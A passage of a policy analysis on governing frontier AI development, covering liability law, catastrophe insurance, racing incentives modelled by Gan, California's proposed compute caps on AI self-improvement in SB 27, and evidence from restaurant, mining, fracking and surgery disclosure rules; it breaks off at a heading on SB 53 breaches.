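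The directive is narrower than full strict liability. Only individuals can claim, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to property used exclusively for business. If a rogue AI agent wrecked a company's systems, the company would need another legal basis for its claim. In most cases, a manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a good deal for models whose behaviour developers can't fully predict.

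A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. The EU abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note, so such claims still depend mainly on each country's own law.

In the United States, courts usually start with negligence, and each state has its own tort law. Courts could apply strict liability by treating frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives in a town, but they rarely add activities to that category. Van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that courts mostly did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. Lawsuits over chatbots have since begun to test how far developers' liability extends.

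Several proposals in Congress would widen developers' liability. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. Criminal penalties are one of Shavell's remedies for the judgment-proof problem, since people who can't pay more may still fear prison. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has also drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

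In September, senators were also discussing a federal duty of care. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. If the override extended to tort claims, it could stop victims from bringing lawsuits they can bring now.

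Other bills would limit liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their systems if the developers published technical information about those systems. California dropped the legal presumption that was in an early version of SB 813, and Connecticut is testing a weaker form of protection. The balance in Congress may soon change, because Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

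### Tracing harm and paying for misuse

Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more probably than not caused the harm. Suppose a hacker used one of three similar models and nobody can tell which. Each developer has a one-in-three chance of having supplied it, so none pays. Under proportional liability, which courts have sometimes used, each would pay a third of the damages. Shavell shows that this can restore the right incentive if the court estimates the probabilities well. If the court uses market shares instead, a developer with an unusually safe model pays too much.

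Developers also object to paying for crimes that their customers commit. But criminals often can't pay for the damage they do, and developers can filter requests, monitor use and close accounts. Shavell similarly argues that vicarious liability, in which one party pays for harm that another causes, gives a party with some control over the risk a reason to reduce it.

American courts increasingly ask whether the developer could have foreseen the misuse, and developers that have publicly warned about AI-assisted attacks would find it hard to argue that they could not. Courts in some states may still reject lawsuits against developers, as some have rejected suits against gun manufacturers. Ball's certification scheme would shield developers from such suits in return for outside oversight. A sensible rule would make developers pay only for the harm their models add, since a hacker might have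 done some of the damage with ordinary tools.

### Losses too large to insure

Trout puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly 10 billion dollars and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at roughly 16 trillion. The 60 billion dollars in the example would cover six attacks like NotPetya but less than half a percent of what the pandemic cost the United States.

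*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which could bring in more money. Investors would place their money in a separate legal entity, and the developer would pay them regular interest, much like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose some or all of their money. This cover wouldn't depend on an insurer staying solvent, but investors would need good information about the developer's precautions to set a price that rewarded those precautions.

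*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damages. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes how this could lead rivals to monitor one another, form a mutual insurer or share safety technology. A careful company might fairly object to paying for harm caused by a reckless competitor. But that competitor would still have a reason to be careful if the others paid only after it had exhausted its own assets.

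The government could also act as insurer. Trout's 2024 proposal for an AI Disaster Insurance Program would require developers of models above a set level of computing power to take part and pay according to their risk. Officials would then have to estimate that risk, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary. Trout also concedes that governments themselves could not be made to pay for a disaster that threatened humanity's survival.

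### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can copy and modify the model. The developer can't close a criminal's account or repair copies that other people hold, so it has to take most precautions before release. Liability could still influence the decision to release. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a biological weapon. Other researchers have proposed compulsory insurance for catastrophic harm from published weights.

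Recovering damages would be difficult. American courts typically don't impose strict liability for a dangerous object after it has left the manufacturer's control, and the EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A foreign developer might also ignore an American judgment. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's tort judgments, but doubts it is feasible.

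Some effects of an open release are too indirect for a lawsuit to address. Weil gives the example of Chinese companies catching up by learning from an open Meta model, which leads OpenAI to move faster and take less care. If OpenAI's next model then caused an accident, no court would plausibly make Meta pay for having intensified the race.

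## The view that competing firms need common binding limits

When a frontier developer speeds up, it pressures its rivals to do the same, and none of the tools described so far penalizes it for that. Advocates of common binding limits think tools aimed at one company at a time will therefore fail, so they want a rule that binds all competitors at once. An audit can confirm that a developer is cutting corners, and liability can make cutting corners more expensive, but the developer may still expect to lose more by waiting.

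In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies agreed that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could later be used to slow AI development across the whole frontier. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

### Why full liability may not be enough

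In the earlier example, a two-month delay reduced the expected harm from a model by 600 million dollars and cost the developer 300 million in profit. If the developer has a rival with an equally dangerous model and waits alone, it also loses customers worth another 700 million dollars to the rival, so the delay costs it 1 billion. Even a developer that had to pay for all the harm its model caused, and could afford to, would release the model immediately.

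The 700 million dollars is a transfer from one company to another. The delay still costs society 300 million, so it is still worthwhile. The table shows what the developer would expect to lose if both companies were fully liable for their own models. Expected damages are 1 billion dollars for a company that releases at once and 400 million for one that waits.

| | The rival releases at once | The rival waits |
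|---|---|---|
| The developer releases at once | $1 billion | $300 million |
| The developer waits | $1.4 billion | $700 million |

The developer is $400 million better off releasing, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both release and each loses $1 billion. If a rule made both wait, neither would lose customers to the other, and each would lose only $700 million.

Fully liable companies would therefore have a selfish reason to ask for a common rule. Some chief executives have asked for one. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that after Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier.

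Companies that bear little of the harm have less reason to want the rule. If each developer stood to lose only $5 billion in an accident, as in the original example, each would expect to lose $50 million if both released and $320 million if both waited. They would prefer to race, so the government would have to impose the rule against their wishes. Liability may therefore make a common rule easier to pass, even where it is too weak to slow anyone down by itself.

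### A model of three racing developers

Gan (2026) builds a mathematical model of this race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

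The risk of catastrophe comes from two sources. Having a powerful model in use adds some risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research reduces both. The risk per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

where *F* is the model's capability, *v* is how fast capability is rising and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The functions *h* and *k* give the danger from using models and from advancing them. A developer that slows down spends more months exposed to each level of danger but reaches the next level knowing more about safety. With Gan's main assumptions, the extra knowledge matters more.

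A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the future value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each company keeps a basic value and one of them also wins a commercial prize. A one-year head start over a rival multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize against that rival by about 2.5, but doesn't guarantee it.

Gan then works out how much safer another month of delay would have to make the industry before a developer accepted it. Under a common rule, the required reduction in cumulative risk is just *r*, the monthly rate at which the companies discount future profits. For a racing developer it is

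N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where *N* is the number of developers, κ measures how much a head start helps and π is the prize's share of the industry's future value. The first term is larger than *r* because each company counts only one *N*th of the risk that its own speed adds. The second term is the gain from taking the prize away from rivals. With three developers, an *r* of 0.25 percent, a κ of 0.075 and a π of one half, a racing developer requires a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points in cumulative risk for each month of delay. A common rule would require only 0.25.

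| | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three developers race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows to the pace of the common rule and the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| A common rule that may delay the end of takeoff by at most a year | 7.7% | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The racing developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under the unlimited common rule. If one developer adopts a limit alone, risk falls only 27 percent as much as it does when the same limit binds all three.

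Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, and finds that it would not slow the race. The signatories remain free to choose how much research to do, so each gains as much as before from getting ahead. Audits could still reduce risk by getting companies to do more safety work. If every developer used 25 percent of its computing power for safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. The drop would be larger if developers didn't respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. With the same share used for safety and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4.1 percent.

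The cut to 53.6 percent would still be large, so the model does not show that audits are useless. It also does not cover how well auditors would do their job.

### How far to trust the numbers

The model's inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the value of a head start so that the model produces that share. The results therefore aren't evidence that the real race is this intense. They show that, given the other assumptions, impatience and uncounted harm would not be enough to make companies go this fast.

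The contest for the prize and the uncounted harm also reinforce each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39 percent if companies already count all the risk they add.

If racing carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, a common rule would cut it to 3.8 percent. If the chance from racing is below about 12 percent, the model no longer fits Gan's assumption about research spending, because developers would devote more than half their computing power to research even with no prize to win. This limitation matters because Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. But Gan expects the risk in a full-speed takeoff to be higher than these general estimates.

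The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Each month with a dangerous model is then so risky that developers can reduce the danger by getting through the period quickly. If the value of a head start stays at its original level, they race even faster than in the main scenario.

The unlimited common rule nearly stops research, partly because the model maximises the companies' joint value and gives no weight to patients who would benefit from earlier medical advances. It also omits the losses a catastrophe would cause to people outside the companies. Including those patients would favour faster research, while including the wider losses would favour slower research, so the model can't establish how slow a good rule should be. Its more useful finding is that one company's restraint achieves much less than a shared limit.

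Gan finds one other way to slow the race, which is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Partial openness could instead speed up the race, as in Weil's example of an open Meta model that pushes OpenAI to move faster.

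### Hidden progress and falling behind

Gan cites *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), in which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that share a risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance. In the model, the firms can go on racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and restraint is harder to sustain when they can't see each other's capabilities. The registries, audits and embedded evaluators described in earlier sections could therefore also reassure a company that its rivals are keeping to a limit.

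Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They analysed 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

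Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. For a player who always chose unsafe development, that chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the risk was higher, but the 60 and 90 percent groups chose unsafe development about equally often. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

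The researchers then looked for other patterns, so their remaining results are exploratory. The clearest result is that players copied their rivals. When a player was level in the race and had chosen safe development in the previous round, the odds of that player now making an unsafe choice were about 80 percent higher if the rival had made one in that round.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in a slightly different analysis. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, a lead did not seem to reduce those odds.

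If developers also copy one another, a rule that stops one from skimping on safety could make the others more careful too. But the players were not running companies, and their unsafe choices endangered only themselves. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the case that matters most for AI, in which most of the harm falls on other people.

### What one company's delay achieved

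Anthropic has decided on its own to delay its next training run from November to January. The AI Futures Project estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, and its rivals have not promised a similar pause.

The estimate comes from a forecasting model and measures only time. Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of work could make one model safer even if the industry reached dangerous capabilities on almost the same date. But the delay appears to have done very little to slow the race.

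Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training it. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. The effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

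Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. Investors may value caution, or they may have concluded that the delay was too short to cost much, but one morning's trading is too little evidence to tell which.

Critics had already attacked Anthropic for its part in the race. On 18 November, a statement organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety called it "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February withdrawal of its promises to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

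Anthropic's record does show this tension, but supporters of common limits would expect to see it in any company that takes the risk seriously and still has to compete.

Amodei wants legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles for it, which include embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes serious harm more likely but says the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but Karpf says bank examiners are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

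### California's proposed limits on AI research

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. It would put into law two limits much like those in the debate over Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the bill in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*. They work with the AI Futures Project, support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

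The first limit is a cap on the share of a developer's computing power that can go to frontier AI research and development. The second is a waiting period after a developer last changes a frontier model's weights. During that period, the developer could train and test the model, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research. Both limits would start on 1 April 2027, and the bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the wait blank.

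The limits would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 computing operations. Becker said this would cover the five fastest-moving labs, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). California's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. From July 2027, it could also slow AI progress in other ways or require a minimum share of computing power for safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

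The cap closely resembles the common rule in Gan's model, so the model gives a rough idea of how strict the cap would need to be. In the model, halving research's share of computing power from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 to about 22 months. This is partly because the model assumes computing power doubles every six months, so a developer would soon be doing as much research as before with half the share. A moderate cap would therefore need regular tightening to have a lasting effect.

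Lifland and colleagues hope, "quite optimistically", that the bill could gain a year or so. They worry most that it exempts models trained with less than 10^25 operations. Better training methods are making small models more capable, and a new small model might outperform the older large ones that the waiting period would still allow. Developers could then do much of their research with exempt models. Start-ups could also use the latest large models for research without a wait, and the results might get back to the big companies.

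A court could order a developer to comply and fine it for each violation and each day. The maximum daily fine per violation would be 1 million dollars or a percentage of the developer's global annual revenue, whichever is greater, but that percentage is also left blank. At 1 million dollars a day, a 60-day breach would cost at most 60 million dollars, far less than the 1 billion a developer could lose by waiting in the example. At 0.1 percent of revenue, a company with annual revenue of 20 billion dollars would face up to 20 million dollars a day, or 1.2 billion over 60 days.

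Only the attorney general could enforce the law. The current attorney general, Rob Bonta, sponsors the bill. Focal News reports that his office sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor the tests that led to the Hugging Face hack.

Timing could be SB 27's biggest problem. White notes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January, so the bill would have to pass in under three months to take effect on schedule. A federal law overriding state rules could also block it. Mowshowitz endorses the bill because he thinks rapid self-improvement could be less than a year away, but says he would have feared clumsy or excessive limits if someone had proposed it a year ago. Legislators have also introduced SB 11, which would go further by imposing a moratorium.

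### Foreign rivals

A rule that binds only American companies removes the competitive pressure among them, but not the pressure from foreign developers. In the example, customers worth 700 million dollars could move to a foreign developer instead. That developer's model might also cause the accident that the delay was meant to prevent.

Lifland accepts much of this objection. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, but the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. He would pause American research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

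Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. The two positions are closer on shorter delays, since the leading American companies compete mainly with one another and a domestic rule could delay them all by using some of their lead over China. Nobody knows exactly how large that lead is, and a rule that used up all of it would leave the United States with less to offer in negotiations.

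### Protection for the leaders

Common limits could also protect the companies that are already ahead. SB 27 exempts small developers, and Mowshowitz argues that the bill would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. That answers the usual complaint that safety rules burden start-ups. But once a challenger spent more than $1 billion a year, it would face the same percentage cap as a leader with far more chips, and could no longer catch up by devoting a larger share of its computing power to research.

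Competition and safety may conflict. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five, yet a competition authority would normally welcome a fourth company. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety standards or the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but companies that met to discuss safety or research could also discuss prices or output. If a public agency sets the limits, the companies have less need to meet.

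### Benefits that arrive later

A delay shared by all developers can cost users more than one company's delay, because users can't switch to a rival's model to get the improvement. The 300 million dollars in the example could therefore be too low for a shared delay.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a stronger version of this objection. Its author thinks recent progress depends on a surge of investment that a pause would probably end, and that restarting would then be difficult. On this view, never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

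This argument is stronger against an open-ended pause than against a delay of a few months, which one company has already announced without causing panic among investors. It also depends on how high the risk is. Someone who accepted the 75 percent risk in Gan's main scenario would have little reason to go ahead now, but someone who thought the risk was 5 percent might reasonably worry more about losing the benefits.

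### Checking how fast a company is going

A common rule gives each developer a reason to cheat. If everyone complies, nobody's position changes, but a company that secretly does more research improves its chance of winning. Honest companies will also be reluctant to keep waiting if they suspect others are cheating, so the rule works only if someone can check compliance.

Computing power is easier to measure than progress, which is one reason to regulate it. But Lifland and colleagues warn that SB 27 would let each developer choose how to count its operations. A company with several kinds of chips could pick the method that made its research look smallest. Developers would have to publish reports on how they divide their computing power, but independent verification would not become compulsory until October 2028, 18 months after the cap began. The regulator could not audit them before then.

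The waiting period would be harder to check, because an inspector would have to know what employees were using a model for. An engineer might ask a new model to fix a bug in ordinary software and then use the same code to train its successor. Evaluators inside the company would be more likely to notice this than officials reading a monthly report. AB 1, the other California bill introduced on 7 December, would place state-assigned evaluators inside companies, so SB 27 would be easier to enforce if both bills passed.

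## Whether disclosure changes what firms do

SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so there is little direct evidence on whether it makes AI developers safer. But governments have required disclosure in other industries for decades, and researchers have compared companies that had to disclose with those that did not. Their results matter for the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and for SB 27, which would rely on developers' own reports for its first 18 months.

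### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known success story for disclosure began in January 1998, when Los Angeles County started giving each restaurant a card marked A, B or C after its next health inspection. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card immediately, while others at first let owners choose.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection results with sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue at an A-grade restaurant was 5.7 percent higher than before, or nearly 15,000 dollars a year for an average restaurant. A B-grade restaurant gained only 0.7 percent and a C-grade restaurant lost about 1 percent, so owners had a reason to improve hygiene.

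Hygiene scores also rose, from an average of about 75 out of 100 to about 90. Much of that rise came from two changes in how the county calculated the scores, and Jin and Leslie attributed only 4.4 points to compulsory cards. Even those points could reflect more lenient inspectors instead of cleaner kitchens, so Jin and Leslie also checked hospital records. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3 percent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 percent in the rest of California. They concluded that the cards had cut these admissions by about 20 percent.

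This result became very influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61 percent of the debates it identified. But the paper also re-examined the evidence, using 26 years of hospital records instead of five, and found a different explanation.

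A few years before Los Angeles introduced grade cards, one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history struck the south of the state. The main cause appeared to be contamination at a single large egg ranch. As the outbreak ended, illness fell across the region. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella cases fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles, but by 41 percent in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants. Ho and colleagues also ran the original analysis as if the other southern counties had introduced grade cards that year, though none had, and found an apparent effect there about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

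They found a statistical problem too. The original study used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as an extra check, because restaurant hygiene should not affect them. The full calculation would be

effect = (F_LA − F_other) − (D_LA − D_other)

where *F* is the change in hospital admissions for foodborne illness after the cards arrived, and *D* is the change for other digestive illnesses. The original model assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when in fact foodborne illness was falling and other digestive illness was rising. If each has its own trend and the rest of Southern California serves as the comparison, the effect almost disappears. Foodborne admissions fell by about 17 percent both in Los Angeles and in the other southern counties, and other digestive admissions rose by 8 or 9 percent in both.

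In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. They accept that the decline is insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, but find it pronounced compared with the centre and north of the state. They suggest that the Los Angeles cards may also have made restaurants in nearby counties cleaner. This is possible, but salmonella fell more in Orange County than in Los Angeles, so the cards would have to have worked better where no restaurant had one, and the outbreak is a simpler explanation.

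The cards may still have prevented some illness, despite the reanalysis. Hospitals see few foodborne cases, and a single outbreak can account for many of them. Ho and colleagues note in an earlier version of the paper that methods strict enough to avoid false alarms would also miss substantial real effects.

Ho and colleagues did not challenge the findings on revenue and scores, so it is still reasonable to believe that customers paid attention to the grades. Whether kitchens became safer is less certain, because the hospital evidence was the main reason to think that inspectors had not just become more generous. Evidence from elsewhere adds to that doubt. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. According to the Transparency Policy Project, his research found grade inflation in San Diego and significant inconsistencies between inspectors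 in New York.

A later project with the review site Yelp shows that presentation also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting hygiene scores on Yelp in San Francisco reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced those intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive another.

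### Mines, fracking and toxic chemicals

Mining provides stronger evidence that disclosure can reduce injuries. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, an American financial reform, required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, so researchers could isolate the effect of showing them to investors.

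*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not. In the mines subject to the requirement, citations for safety violations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines. Labour productivity also fell by about 0.9 percent, which suggests that the safety improvements slowed work.

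The main doubt is about timing, because an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people three months before the act became law. The comparison removes the influence of anything that affected all mines equally, but the disaster may have alarmed large listed companies more than small private ones. Christensen and colleagues present evidence that the disclosures themselves mattered, though some of the improvement could still have come from the disaster.

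Fracking resembles AI more closely, because much of the harm falls on people who are not customers. Drillers inject fluid underground at high pressure to release oil and gas, and spills or waste water can pollute rivers. Many American states began requiring companies to disclose their wells and the chemicals they used. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2023), in *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, found that concentrations of certain salts that fracking tends to leave in surface water fell by 9 to 14 percent after the rules took effect.

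Most of the improvement came from cleaner operations rather than less drilling. Companies polluted less for each unit of oil or gas, had fewer spills and used fewer hazardous chemicals. Bonetti and colleagues attribute this to public pressure, since the disclosures gave local campaigners and journalists something specific to use. States may have tightened other rules around the same time, which would make disclosure look more effective than it was. But the researchers used measurements of the water itself, so the result doesn't depend on the companies' own pollution reports.

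Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, after a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It requires American factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release. In the first decade, reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by more than 40 percent. But the rule covered the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group of exempt factories to show how far releases would have fallen without it.

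Investors responded to the figures. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the first data came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

But companies estimated many of the releases themselves. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with government air monitor readings. For lead and nitric acid, companies reported large reductions that the readings did not match, so the reports may have overstated how much air quality improved.

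### How heart surgeons could improve their scores

A disclosure rule can also make people worse off. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart bypass patients for each hospital and surgeon. Surgeons could improve their figures by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die.

As an invented example, suppose a surgeon has 80 healthier patients, each with a 1 percent chance of dying after surgery, and 20 sicker ones, each with a 10 percent chance. If she operates on all of them, she can expect 2.8 deaths. If she refuses the sicker patients, her death rate falls from 2.8 percent to 1 percent. But if each of those patients has a 20 percent chance of dying without surgery, the expected number of deaths among all 100 people rises to 4.8.

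The states adjusted the published rates for how sick the patients were, which should have removed most of this incentive, but the adjustment could not capture everything a surgeon notices about a patient. New York reported that its adjusted death rate fell by 41 percent between 1989 and 1992, but its figures covered only people who had the operation.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, therefore also studied elderly heart-attack patients, including those who did not have surgery, and compared the two states with others. After the report cards came out, surgery shifted towards healthier patients, spending rose, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. Patients and hospitals became better matched, but the researchers still concluded overall that the report cards harmed patients in the short run. The study covers only the first few years, and some benefits,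 such as better surgical technique, might have appeared later.

### When disclosure works

| Disclosure rule | Main result | Who could respond | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Revenue followed grades, but the effect on illness is in dispute | Diners | Inspectors may have become more lenient |
| Mine-safety records in financial reports | 13 percent fewer injuries | Investors | A mining disaster shortly before the rule |
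| Fracking disclosures | 9 to 14 percent better water quality on a salt measure | Residents, campaigners and journalists | Possible changes in other state rules |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Reported releases fell by more than 40 percent in a decade | Investors and neighbours | Companies' own estimates and no comparison group |
| Heart-surgery report cards | Worse outcomes for sicker patients | Patients and their doctors | Covers only the first few years |

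Disclosure seems to work best when companies can't easily manipulate the measure, readers can penalize poor performers, and reports are similar enough to compare. Restaurant customers could read a letter grade in seconds and go elsewhere. Heart patients could compare surgeons' death rates, but surgeons could change those rates by changing whom they treated. Leslie warned against copying the restaurant scheme everywhere, telling Stanford GSB (2005) that health insurers might chase a good grade even if the criteria were not the best ones for them.

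SB 53 lets AI developers choose their own tests, so a developer can improve its record by skipping a difficult test without making anyone safer, much as a surgeon can by refusing a difficult patient. There is no independent measure of catastrophic risk. The closest thing may be a count of the times a model breaks into someone else's systems, because the victim can notice a break-in without the developer's help.

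The fracking study gives some reason to hope that the public will act on what AI companies disclose. Most natural gas buyers, like AI customers, have little reason to care about harm to strangers, but other members of the public pressured drillers once they knew where the wells were and what went into them. Those people had a local river to worry about, whereas the people a frontier model might harm live everywhere and may not know they are at risk. AI campaigners would also need details at least as specific as a well's location, which a summary of a company's intentions doesn't provide.

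The mining result suggests that including incidents in the documents investors already read would be an easy improvement, at least for incidents that threaten a developer's own business.

### Comparing AI companies

Researchers have tried to make developers' reports comparable. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 on how much they publish about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and use of their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives these averages:

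| Edition | Average score |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 41 |

In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were especially secretive about their training data and about the effects of their models after release.

The fall from 58 to 41 probably overstates how much companies cut back on disclosure, because the researchers revised the questions and added companies. But it suggests that the improvement between 2023 and 2024, when no American law required companies to disclose, was fragile. The 2025 scores came out just before SB 53 took effect, so they are a useful baseline for judging the law.

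A higher score after 2026 would show that companies publish more, but not that their models are safer, just as a higher inspection score did not prove that fewer diners fell ill. The index also covers many subjects that have little to do with catastrophic risk, so a company could gain points without disclosing anything about its most dangerous models.

### Alleged breaches of SB 53

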